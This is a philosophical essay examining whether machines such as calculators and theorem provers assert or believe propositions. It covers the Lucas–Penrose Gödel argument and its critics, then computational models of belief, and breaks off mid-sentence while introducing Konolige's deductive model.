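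Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, mentions a program for the murder-mystery game Clue that draws all its conclusions by one rule of logic and could therefore serve as a general prover. He also discusses Michael Rescorla's example of a program that computes greatest common divisors. If the machine is given the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5, its answer is correct in base 10. In base 13, those numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the answer is wrong.

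Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, concludes that what a computer computes is a convention of ours. The paper describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer takes its second position for exactly one of the four settings of knob and switch. If that setting means "true, true" and the pointer's second position means "true", the device computes "and". If true and false are swapped throughout, the same device computes "or".

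A reader of a prover restricted to the logic of "and", "or" and "not" could take its sign for "or" to mean "and", and its sign for "and" to mean "or". The theorem "p or not p" would then read "p and not p", and every other theorem would also become a contradiction. On that reading, the printout is a list of sentences that the machine has refuted. An interpretation of the prover must therefore settle both what its sentences mean and whether printing a sentence counts as affirming or denying it, which is a question about force.

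### McCarthy's replies

Dennett suggests, as an extreme case, that someone clever enough could assign meanings to the patches of light on a baby's retina and to the baby's babble and arm-waving so that the arm movements counted as proofs in a non-Euclidean geometry. The suggestion is outlandish only because of our assumptions about babies. Under a contrived enough interpretation, such as one whose vocabulary constantly shifts, any person could count as any Turing machine.

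In seminar notes titled *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls the probability that an infant's activities can be read as proofs of the theorems of arithmetic "incredibly low", for reasons from cryptography. He doesn't repeat the reasons, but the standard argument compares the length of a key with the length of a message. Suppose a record of the baby's movements is 10,000 binary digits long, and one string of that length in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ is a list of proofs in some agreed notation. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ decoding rules that take 1,000 binary digits to write down. If the movements are random and each rule only reshuffles the possible strings, the chance that any of these rules produces proofs is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion.

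This does not quite contradict Dennett, because a constantly shifting vocabulary amounts to a key as long as the message, and such a key can decode any string into any other of the same length. The proofs are then contained in the key, whose writer had to know them already, and the key doesn't help interpret the baby's next movement. McCarthy's argument therefore rules out readings that need a constantly shifting vocabulary, but not simple, fixed ones such as reading "and" as "or", which can be stated in a single line and works for as long as the machine runs.

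McCarthy's other reply addresses Dennett's general claim. He thinks logic constrains what machines can do as well as how we may describe them, and he offers an example, though he says he isn't sure it would count. The example is a physical object containing an oracle that correctly answers whether any given Turing machine will halt, in time proportional to the length of the question. Its owner could break any cipher whose key is shorter than the message. The owner would first ask whether there is a briefly describable cipher and a text consisting almost entirely of English words that together yield the intercepted message. If so, the owner would ask whether such a text begins with a zero in a stated encoding, then ask about each following digit. After perhaps 10,000 questions, the owner could read the message. The procedure does not depend on what the message means, since the text only has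 to look like words from the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

The example shows that having an oracle would make a difference that nobody could interpret away, such as letting its owner read other people's letters. No Turing machine solves the halting problem, so logic rules out such an oracle for anything that works as a Turing machine does. Ruling it out for every physical object requires the further premise that no physical object can do more than a Turing machine, which is not a truth of logic. The theorem also doesn't rule out the code-breaking itself, because recovering a message of limited length is a finite search that an ordinary computer could complete given enough time.

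Dennett could also reply that a logical limit always applies to a thing under some description. Nobody can arrange 17 chairs in several equal rows of more than one chair, but the arithmetic applies only because the chairs are separate and there are still 17 after people move them. That is fair, but it doesn't mean we can choose descriptions freely, since there really are 17 chairs. McCarthy thought the essay's main error lay elsewhere, in assigning Gödel sentences to machines when they belong to theories. Dennett is still right that whether a device is a theorem prover depends on a reading, and that a device may have several good readings. However, it has far fewer good readings than bad ones, and which are good isn't a matter of taste.

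### Symbols whose meaning does no work

Even when the interpretation of a machine's symbols is fixed, the machine makes no use of it. In *The Computational Claim on Mind*, a set of lecture notes for a course on the programming language Lisp, Brian Cantwell Smith (1984) considers a user who types "(= 3 (+ 1 2))" and gets back "$TRUE". The user is pleased, because 3 is the sum of 1 and 2 and "$TRUE" stands for truth. Smith writes that the computer "preserved designation, without, so to speak, knowing it". It started from symbols that stand for something and ended with a symbol that stands for the right thing, but what the symbols stand for had no influence on the steps it took.

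Cantwell Smith regards this combination as typical of computers on the standard view. We explain a car by pressure and torque, without saying what the crankshaft means. But we identify one component of a calculator as the part that divides numbers, and this description already interprets the voltages. He adds that we can ignore the meaning of symbols only if they have one. Nobody can treat an aubergine formally, he says, even though it has a shape, because it has no meaning to ignore.

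Cantwell Smith argues that a prover would not gain meanings from a description of them stored in its memory, even if it could look up what "prime" stands for. Someone who writes the syntax of a language on one sheet of paper and its semantics on another has two sheets of paper with syntax on them. The stored description is more symbols, which the machine would process by shape like the rest. By the same reasoning, storing the prime tester's manual in the prime tester would not turn its 1 into a claim about 17. Cantwell Smith wants an account of machines whose processes are meaningful in themselves, but acknowledges that he does not have one.

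### Four conditions and four devices

If looking inside a system doesn't reveal what its output means, the alternative is to ask how the output fits into the rest of what the system does. The disputes so far suggest four conditions a system must meet to count as putting propositions forward as true.

The machine's output should have a stable interpretation, meaning a fixed and fairly short rule for reading it that is chosen in advance and still makes sense of new outputs. McCarthy's argument shows why this requirement excludes the baby.

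The interpretation should also allow for error. Under it, some outputs that the system might produce should be false, and their falsehood should count against the system. The system itself need not be prone to error, since a well-made prover running on true axioms may never print a falsehood. Dennett's two investigators both allowed for error, but in different places.

The system should track the consequences of its outputs. If it has output "17 is prime" and has the premise that no prime above 2 is even, it should be more likely to output "17 is odd" and should not treat 17 as even. People track only some of the consequences of what they say, so it would be unreasonable to require a system to track them all.

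Finally, the machine should withdraw a claim that has been refuted. A person who says that 91 is prime normally takes it back when reminded that 7 × 13 = 91, along with any conclusions based on it. This corresponds to the part of Peirce's obligation that applies when the speaker cannot back up the claim.

| Device | Stable interpretation | Possibility of error | Tracks consequences | Withdraws when refuted |
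|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Calculator | yes | yes | within one calculation | no |
| Printed encyclopaedia | yes | yes | no | only through its editors |
| Theorem prover | yes | yes | yes | no |

When the air cools and a thermometer's reading changes, the change does not count as withdrawing the old reading. The old reading was correct at the time, and the new one concerns a later time. If the thermometer hangs in the sun and shows 35 degrees when the air is at 22, no evidence about the air will change the reading.

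A calculator that gives 51 for 17 × 3 will also give 17 for 51 ÷ 3. Its answers are very consistent because the same circuits produce them all, and the second answer would have been the same if the user had never asked for the first. Within a single calculation, the machine does carry a result forward, so an error in 17 × 3 would also make (17 × 3) + 1 wrong. After that, the user presses a key and clears the result, whether or not it was correct.

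The encyclopaedia has the most readable output of the four but does nothing with it. One volume can give a river's length as 800 kilometres and another as 900 indefinitely. The editors may notice the conflict and correct it in the next edition, but then it is the editors who track and withdraw claims. The printed entries are still plainly somebody's assertions, so an output can convey an assertion without coming from a device that meets the conditions, which identify only possible asserters.

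The prover does best on consequences, since each theorem can serve as a premise for the next. It fails on withdrawal. If its axioms are inconsistent, it will at some point have printed both "17 is prime" and "17 is not prime". A person would then look for an axiom to give up, but the prover continues and, since everything follows from a contradiction by the usual rules, eventually prints every sentence in the language. Dennett imagines a mathematician called Brown who sits beside a theorem-printing computer and writes out the same theorems in the same order. He observes that we could show Brown is not just the same machine by asking him to stop and write a few symbols out of order. Brown could also decide that the third axiom looks doubtful and cross out all the lines that used it. An engineer could add a mechanism for this to the computer, which would have to record the axioms behind each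 theorem and have a policy for choosing which to drop.

### Where the accounts of assertion disagree

The grammatical view, on which a machine asserts if it produces declarative sentences, is the quickest to apply. The encyclopaedia and the prover produce such sentences and so assert, while the thermometer and the calculator show only numerals and so do not. But the view also implies that a manufacturer could make the calculator assert just by having it display "17 × 3 = 51" instead of "51", which is hard to believe and is a reason to consider other views.

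The Routledge Encyclopedia also lists a view that defines assertion by its effect on the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation jointly take for granted. A thermometer has this effect when two walkers glance at it and take it for granted that the temperature is 3 degrees, but so does a shower of rain, which leads them to take it for granted that it is raining without asserting anything. To exclude the shower, the definition must also require that the effect come about because someone is proposing the addition, and none of the four devices meets that requirement without a person behind it.

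If asserting is expressing belief, the encyclopaedia's entries express the beliefs of its contributors, or at least present them as believing. Whether the other three devices assert anything depends on the theory of belief. A representationalist will see a stronger case for belief in the prover than in the thermometer, because the prover stores representations with parts and reasons from them. A dispositionalist will consider what the prover does besides printing, which is very little.

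On the commitment view, whoever has to answer for an output is the one who asserts it. The publisher answers for the encyclopaedia and, in a limited way, the manufacturer answers for the calculator. A mathematician who publishes a theorem on the strength of a prover's output has asserted it and can't pass the blame to the program. The prover itself can give grounds for its output, as a committed speaker should, and it does this unusually well because it can print the entire derivation. Most people, as Martin-Löf points out, hold most of their geography and history on trust from teachers and books. But the prover can't bear blame, since it has no reputation to lose and no means of making amends. Someone who counts blame as essential to commitment will therefore deny that it asserts anything, while someone who requires only giving reasons and retracting claims will say that the repaired prover,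 with its record of axioms, comes close.

The norm accounts give different results for these machines. People already fault all four devices for being wrong, so a norm of truth covers them all. Either a thermometer asserts, then, or being open to such criticism is not enough for assertion. A norm of knowledge applies only to something that can know. Under Lackey's norm, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the proposition. The prover certainly has a derivation, but it remains to be shown that the derivation is a reason for the machine as well as for its users. Whether language models can assert depends on how similar disagreements are resolved.

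None of the four conditions requires a system's output to consist of sentences. An engineer could connect the prime tester to a program that stores "n is prime" whenever the tester returns 1 for n, draws conclusions from what it has stored, and deletes the entry and its consequences if a factor turns up. The combined system would meet all four conditions, though the tester would still return 1 rather than a sentence. But the system would not report its conclusions to anyone. Rapaport remarks that Turing machines likewise leave their answers on the tape, where anyone may read them, and do not report them to the outside world. The four conditions therefore fit Frege's notion of judging better than his notion of asserting.

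## What the Gödel argument against machine minds shows about the distinction

Some philosophers have used a theorem of Gödel's to argue that no machine could make every judgement a person can. The theorem concerns formal systems, so it applies directly to provers. It applies to other machines only if they are all provers underneath. In that case the difference between the prime tester and the prover would hardly matter, since both would have a prover's limits.

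Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any formal system F that contains enough arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F has no derivation of G. If F did prove G, it could also verify the derivation by calculation. It would then prove that G has a derivation, which amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

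### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this refuted the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and the sentences it can "produce as being true" are the theorems of that system.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and must produce the truths of simple arithmetic.
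3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that such a machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

Lucas supports the first premise by describing how to write down a machine's workings. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. The assumptions become axioms, and the types of operation become rules of inference. Each operation is then written as a step from one formula to another, so a record of the machine's activity is a derivation. Lucas allows the machine to choose some operations at random, as long as each is permissible, as a prover might when picking which theorem to try next.

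An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that this creates a different machine, whose formal system has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same happens if the engineer adds a rule that generates Gödel sentences indefinitely. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to specify one machine and stick to it. He doesn't claim that minds are better than machines in general, so he needs only one sentence, however trivial, that the machine can't prove and a mind can see is true.

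In explaining the theorem, Lucas writes that a consistent system can prove nothing false. This is not true in general, since some consistent systems prove false sentences, but it is true for sentences like G, as *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) explains. These sentences state that every number passes some mechanical test. If such a sentence is false, some number fails the test, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove that it does. If the system also proved the sentence itself, it would be inconsistent.

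### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version is about computations that never halt. Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and let "run (q, n)" mean program q working on input n. Suppose one procedure, A, contained all the methods mathematicians use to establish that a run never halts. Given q and n, A halts only if run (q, n) does not, so A's halting counts as a report that the run never ends. For example, A might simulate the run and halt if the simulated machine ever returned to exactly the same configuration, because the machine would then repeat the same steps forever.

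A procedure of this kind is sound if it never halts when the run it is examining halts. Penrose shows that every sound procedure misses something:

1. Give A the same number twice. The result depends on one number only, so some program on the list, number k, does exactly what A does when given n and n.
2. Let n be k. Run (k, k) is then the same computation as A working on k and k.
3. If A halts on k and k, run (k, k) does not halt, because A is sound. But they are the same computation, so this is impossible.
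4. A therefore does not halt on k and k. It follows that run (k, k) never halts, and that A never reports this.

In the example, A would be simulating itself simulating itself, and so on, without ever returning to an earlier configuration. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow the four steps and conclude that run (k, k) never halts, but A does not report this. Penrose infers that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound.

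Penrose's critics mostly accept this conclusion. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995) that it is "correct but harmless", since mathematicians make mistakes and nobody should have expected their algorithm to be sound. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), pointed out that people might instead use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is. Penrose tried to rule out both possibilities.

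### Rules for states and rules for sentences

John McCarthy's point against Dennett, that Gödel sentences belong to theories and not to machines, also counts against Lucas's first premise. A machine that prints the theorems of one consistent theory of arithmetic will never print that theory's Gödel sentence. But *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* explains that a program can also print the theorems of every theory in standard logic, each labelled with the theory it came from. This program prints every sentence of arithmetic, because each one is an axiom of some theory. With its label, each line reports only that a sentence follows from a particular theory, so the program does not produce the sentence as true. To construct a Gödel sentence for a program, one must first decide which of its outputs count as its own claims.

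McCarthy also imagines a program that can reason about any theory but prefers one for answering arithmetical questions. A man called Jones taunts it with the Gödel sentence of its preferred theory. When the program asks why he thinks the sentence is true, Jones can only reply that it is true if the theory is consistent. The program can already prove that conditional, and had hoped he would offer some further reason to believe the theory is consistent.

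McDermott finds a confusion between two kinds of formal system. The prover's axioms and rules form a deductive system, whereas a computer is a state-transition system, whose rules take it from one state to the next. He describes a program that, given any sentence P, prints "P and not-P". Its transition rules are consistent, because they never put the computer in two states at once, but everything it prints is a contradiction. He then changes the program so that it answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", while still contradicting itself about everything else. A deductive system with the usual rules could not limit its contradictions to some subjects like this.

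This is a serious objection to Lucas's way of supporting his first premise. Writing down a machine's operations produces a formal system with theorems about the machine, such as "at step 40 the machine prints '15 is prime'". Proving that a machine prints a sentence is different from proving the sentence, as the representation of computations in arithmetic showed. The system that describes the machine may have a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove, but the machine's output could still include that sentence.

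Lucas supports the premise better in his reply to Dennett and others who accused him of confusing levels of description. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) argues that a machine meant to represent a person must at least answer arithmetical questions as an educated person would, though it may also tell jokes and talk nonsense. He thinks that if its assertions include elementary arithmetic, Gödel's theorem applies to them, whatever happens at the level of the circuits.

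### Listing what a machine endorses

Suppose a machine "endorses" a sentence when, on the best interpretation of its output, it presents the sentence as true. Anyone can mechanically list the sentences it ever endorses by running it and writing down each one, even if the machine is a neural network with nothing inside it that resembles an axiom.

The logician William Craig showed how to turn such a list into a formal system. For each number n, if A is the latest sentence the machine has endorsed after n steps, the system has the axiom "A and A and … and A", with n copies of A. If the latest sentence after five steps is "17 is prime", the axiom repeats "17 is prime" five times. One can check mechanically whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies, running the machine for that many steps and comparing the repeated sentence with the latest one endorsed. The axioms have the same logical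 consequences as the original list. Chalmers remarks that without Craig's result, arguments from Gödel's theorem to conclusions about Turing machines could not begin.

This is the strongest rejoinder to McDermott, because it doesn't treat the machine's operations as inferences. The logical closure of the endorsed sentences is everything that follows from them. If the closure is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine never endorses. This result holds whatever the machine's internal design.

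Listing what a machine endorses is harder if the machine talks to people, because what it endorses depends on what they tell it. Penrose proposed including the surroundings in the computation as digital input. McDermott replied that a mathematician's interests may depend on colleagues or a third-grade teacher, so the simulation would have to include those people too. The resulting list would describe a whole simulated world, and even finding the mathematicians in it would be hard. But Craig's construction still works if one fixes what people tell the machine, so a full reply has to examine the conditions on the closure.

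The closure may be inconsistent. If a person writes one year that 91 is prime and another year that 7 × 13 = 91, then by the usual rules every sentence follows from what that person has endorsed. The closure then includes the Gödel sentence, and the theorem gives no reason why the person should not endorse it. McDermott thinks the whole body of accepted mathematics is always inconsistent. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found its error until 1890.

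Lucas objects that an inconsistent machine would affirm anything, whereas people do not. This is true of a prover that works through all derivations from its axioms, but a machine need not endorse everything that follows from what it has endorsed (its closure). McDermott's altered program contradicts itself on most subjects and still never affirms that the earth is flat. A machine might also use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes. If the machine's closure is consistent, however, endorsing only part of it does not help the machine affirm the Gödel sentence, which lies outside the whole closure.

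### Claims that survive

People also retract things they have accepted, and the logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that can do the same. It sometimes adopts an unproved proposition as an axiom and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas replies that once the machine has rules for adopting axioms, even provisionally, Gödel's method applies to it again. In a note, he adds that the method requires only that a program can list the added sentences. A program can list everything the machine ever adopts, but it may not be able to list what the machine adopts and never drops, which is a better guide to what the machine finally holds.

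In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam precisely defined the properties that a machine can settle by trial and error. The machine answers yes or no and may change its answer finitely many times. Its last answer is correct, but there is no signal that the answer is final.

For example, a machine could go through programs one by one, each with a fixed input, and endorse "this program never halts" for each one it reaches. It also keeps running all the programs it has reached, a few steps at a time. If one halts, the machine withdraws its claim and endorses "this program halts". The "never halts" claims that it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. No program can list exactly these claims, because anyone with such a list could solve the halting problem by running a program and waiting until either it halts or the claim that it never halts appears on the list.

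Gödel's theorem therefore does not apply to the surviving claims, even if the machine also endorses the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. The theorem requires axioms that a program can list, and no program can list exactly the surviving claims. A program can list everything the machine ever endorses, but that list is inconsistent because it contains both "this program never halts" and "this program halts" for every program that eventually halts.

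This machine is a poor model of a mathematician. Its only evidence for a new claim is that the program has not halted yet, and nobody watching could tell which claims were final. It also doesn't answer harder questions, such as whether a program halts on every possible input, and no trial-and-error machine answers all of those correctly. Still, it is an ordinary computer program and a counterexample to the claim that the set of claims a machine settles on must have a Gödel sentence.

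It also answers one of Lucas's worries about Rogers's proposal. A machine that adopts undecided sentences might adopt the negation of G, which would leave it consistent but committed to a falsehood. But there is good reason to adopt G first, because if G were false, a calculation would eventually reveal it. No calculation could refute the negation of G, since that would mean checking every number. The trial-and-error machine follows the same policy, adopting only claims whose falsehood would eventually show up.

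In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of Penrose's book, John McCarthy thought that Penrose allowed himself two kinds of reasoning that he denied to machines. These were reasoning about theories as objects and nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can justify withdrawing a conclusion, as when someone accepts the simplest explanation until a better one appears. McCarthy gave a more ordinary example of a Gödelian difficulty than Penrose's. To infer that it doesn't know someone's telephone number, a robot has to infer that no number follows from its beliefs. This implies that its beliefs are consistent, since everything follows from inconsistent ones. McCarthy would have the robot conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, no number follows from them.

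### Mistakes and unassailable beliefs

Lucas and Penrose both knew that people make mistakes, and they thought their arguments could accommodate this. Lucas describes human inconsistencies as "mistakes rather than set policies", like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and says that we withdraw one side of a contradiction when we notice it. He also considers a machine that has inconsistent rules but avoids asserting contradictions, for example by rejecting the longer proof whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation. He objects that such a machine would use a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse to use it on another merely to avoid a contradiction, which would be special pleading if a person did it.

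That is a reasonable complaint about those designs. But Lucas also says that a reasonable thinker instead tries out axioms provisionally and rejects them altogether if they lead to contradictions. A machine could follow this policy too, and the sentences it never rejected might then be impossible to list. So his description of rational correction fits the kind of machine his argument does not cover.

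Penrose set aside slips and considered only conclusions that a mathematician regards as unassailable, which his imagined robots mark with a star. McDermott asks what corresponds to the star in human practice. It cannot be publication in a good journal, since Kempe's flawed proof was published, or derivability in a fixed formal system, since Penrose denies that any such system would be enough. That seems to leave a subjective feeling of certainty, which does not guarantee truth. McDermott does not see how the star can be both informal and guaranteed accurate.

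Penrose (1996) replies that this conflict is his whole point. If mathematicians can guarantee the rules of some system, they can also guarantee its Gödel sentence, so their guarantees go beyond any fixed system. He holds that errors can be corrected by the standard of an ideal, namely what human beings could in principle perceive. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. This warning seems exaggerated, because Feferman reports that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be carried out in systems no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic. An error in higher set theory therefore need not affect physics.

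Penrose concedes that actual mathematicians might be computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, but asks how computational beings could approach such an ideal. The trial-and-error machine is at least one way. Every step it takes is computable, and it gets ever closer to a set of truths that no program can list. It never determines which of its claims are final, but people can also lack this knowledge, as did the readers who accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years.

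### Who can see that G is true

The other weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that G is true. F itself can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove that F is consistent unless F is inconsistent. A person who goes further than F must therefore have some independent reason to think that F is consistent. For Peano arithmetic there are good reasons, including Gerhard Gentzen's proof, which uses stronger methods of induction. But a system that captured a human mind might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to suppose that anyone could establish its consistency. Penrose assumes that we could recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid. Craig's axioms show how weak this assumption may be, because to know whether they are true, one would already have to know whether everything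 the machine endorses is true.

Lucas's ingenious answer is to question the mechanist instead of examining the machine. If the machine is inconsistent, he says, it is not a plausible model of a mind. If the mechanist assures him that it is consistent, Lucas can infer that its Gödel sentence is true. But someone could give the machine the same assurance, and it could then make the same inference. As Chalmers observes about Penrose's argument, F can learn from outside that it is consistent without this leading to a contradiction.

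Lucas would say that the better-informed machine is a different machine. That is true of a deductive system, because adding an axiom makes a new system. But a state-transition system can receive a sentence as input and store it while running the same program, just as Lucas remains the same person after hearing the mechanist's answer. McDermott's distinction therefore affects this part of the argument as well as the first premise.

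### A system that trusts itself

Penrose had another argument, which Chalmers considered more interesting because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. The larger system consisting of F and the statement "I am F" must then be sound, and its Gödel sentence must be true. I derived this from the assumption that I am F, so the larger system should be able to prove it too. But no sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

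Chalmers traces the trouble to the premise that I know I am sound. He considers a reasoner that knows Peano arithmetic and can report its own beliefs. Whatever it asserts, it can also assert that it believes. It knows this about itself, and it knows that it draws simple inferences from its beliefs. It also asserts that it does not believe a contradiction. By Gödel's method one can construct a sentence D that the reasoner can prove equivalent to "I do not believe D". It can then reason as follows:

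1. If I believed D, I would also believe the equivalent statement, that I do not believe D.
2. But I would believe that I do believe D, so I would believe a contradiction.
3. I do not believe a contradiction, so I do not believe D.
4. D is equivalent to this, so D is true.

Once the reasoner asserts D, it can also assert that it believes D, which contradicts the third step. The derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a machine, so anyone who meets the conditions reaches the same contradiction. Chalmers thinks the reasoner's certainty of its own consistency is the condition to give up.

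C. H. Whiteley had made a simpler point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so it is true, and other people can say so, as with Moore's sentence about rain. The existence of a truth that someone cannot assert is therefore not enough to make that person a machine.

Penrose answers Chalmers by restricting what the reasoner may assert. He considers only sentences stating that some computation never halts, and describes an imaginary system that asserts exactly the true ones. The system can privately hold that all its assertions are true without contradicting itself, because D is not a sentence of this kind and so the system never asserts it.

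This shows that trust in one's own soundness is not always contradictory. But Penrose simply stipulates that his imaginary system is sound, and he still has to show that human mathematicians are entitled to the same confidence. If a computer knew its own program and was certain of its own soundness, it would have to assert its own Gödel sentence, and would therefore be unsound. Penrose rejects the assumption that the reasoner is a computer, but one could equally reject the assumption that it is certain of its soundness. He defends the certainty by saying that mathematicians trust their methods of proof, but people can trust their methods without being sure that every result is right. For example, the author of a long textbook may believe each sentence in it and still apologise in the preface for the errors that must remain.

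### What the theorem constrains

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. The logician George Boolos thought even this went too far, because it is unclear what it means for a mind to be a finite machine. A claim that some Turing machine represents a mind does not specify how the machine represents it. Feferman finds computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that conviction.

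Gödel's theorem applies to sets of sentences. If a program can list a set, and the set's logical consequences are consistent and include enough arithmetic, then some arithmetical truth is not among those consequences. The prover's theorems form such a set, and so do the endorsements of any machine, if they meet the same conditions. The prime tester's outputs do not, even if someone reads each 1 as a claim that a number is prime. They correctly answer every question of the form "Is n prime?", but do not imply the general laws of arithmetic that Gödel's construction needs. The trial-and-error machine's surviving claims are also outside the theorem, because no program can list them. All three are machines, so the theorem does not show that every machine has a prover's limits. It also gives no test for belief, since a prover for Robinson arithmetic has a Gödel sentence whether or not it believes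 anything.

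## Belief modelled as stored sentences and as a function on sentences

To judge whether a machine believes something, we need an account of what believing involves. Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several that are exact enough to program. On some, a believer works like the prover, storing sentences and deriving others from them. On others, it works more like the prime tester, computing a function that takes a sentence and returns "yes" or "no".

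### The belief box

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an internal language. This language need not resemble English. Its sentences might be patterns of activity in a brain or of charge in a computer's memory, as long as they have parts that combine as words do. On this view, someone believes that 17 is prime by having a sentence with that meaning stored where it can guide their reasoning and actions. Philosophers often call this store the "belief box".

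The box stands for the role a sentence plays, not the place where it is stored. If a sentence meaning "there are 18 chairs" is in a person's belief box, the person counts on having 18 chairs. If it is in the desire box, the person may go looking for another chair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that some astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet, stores a representation of this fact in memory, and can recall it when needed.

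Fodor's best-known argument for an internal language is that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. This is a good reason to think that thoughts have parts, but it doesn't show that every belief is stored as its own sentence.

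In his 1982 doctoral dissertation, Brian Cantwell Smith formulated a similar assumption about machines, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004) reproduces two versions of it in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, any intelligent machine contains structures that outside observers naturally read as propositions stating what the machine knows. These structures must also play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them this way.

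Each requirement excludes something that the other would allow. If an engineer saves an arithmetic textbook in a robot's memory and no program ever opens the file, the robot contains readable sentences about primes that affect nothing it does. The prime tester can't work without the counter that runs through the possible divisors, but the counter contains only numerals such as 13, which nobody would naturally read as a statement of what the tester knows. A stored entry "17 is prime" meets both requirements if deleting it would change what the machine infers or does.

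In *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences* (1982, first circulated in 1979), Moore and Hendrix used computational models of belief to interpret sentences that report beliefs. In such a model, "Ann believes that Cicero was an orator" is true if Ann has stored a suitable sentence. Although Tully was Cicero, she may not have stored a corresponding sentence containing the name "Tully", so she can believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was.

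Moore and Hendrix trace the difficulties of rival accounts to the assumption that what a competent speaker knows about a sentence's meaning must be its truth conditions. Without that assumption, someone can correctly report Ann's belief while knowing nothing about the sentences stored inside her, just as people could correctly say that a glass held water before anyone knew what water was made of.

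### Believing everything that follows

The best-known rival accounts use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On these accounts, an agent believes a proposition if it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out.

Suppose an agent believes that the road is icy (a), that if the road is icy then the bus is late (if a then b), that the lights are off (not-d), and that if the school is open then the lights are on (if c then d). There are 16 ways of making the four letters true or false. The belief a leaves 8 of them, and "if a then b" leaves the 4 in which b is also true. Not-d leaves 2, and "if c then d" excludes the one in which c is true. In the one that remains, the bus is late and the school is closed, so the agent believes b and not-c.

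Logicians call an agent logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, even those that would take a million steps to derive. This idealisation is especially implausible for mathematics. Since arithmetical truths hold in every possible world, it implies that every agent believes them all, including the prime factors of every number.

Kurt Konolige, a colleague of Moore's at the research institute SRI International, illustrated the problem in "Belief and Incompleteness", which Moore (1985) reprinted as an appendix to *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. Two computers are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second confirms that it does. A game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn advance, so the rules allow only finitely many games and therefore settle whether White can force a win.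 The computers reason correctly from a false theory of belief, and conclude that the second must know whether White can force a win and that there is no reason to play.

Computer scientists usually describe the problem in terms introduced by Hector Levesque. An agent's implicit beliefs are everything that follows from what it believes, whereas its explicit beliefs are what it "actively holds to be true" (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000, *A computational model of belief*).

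Levesque's 1984 logic keeps omniscience for implicit belief but gives explicit belief a weaker logic, which replaces worlds with situations. A sentence can be true, false, both or neither in a situation. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation the agent allows. If a is both true and false in one of these situations, "if a then b" is true there because a is false, even if b is not true. An agent can therefore explicitly believe a and "if a then b" without explicitly believing b.

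This avoids omniscience but predicts too few beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert point out that anyone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog, yet many logics of explicit belief don't predict this. They think the trouble comes from looking for a condition on the meanings of the believed sentences, when a person's automatic inferences depend on the mechanism that makes them.

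### Incomplete rules

In Konolige (1983), *A Deductive Model of Belief*, and the later paper on incompleteness, the mechanism is a prover that may lack some rules of logic. An agent has a set B of base beliefs, which are stored sentences, and a set R of rules. Its belief set contains every sentence derivable from B by the rules in R:

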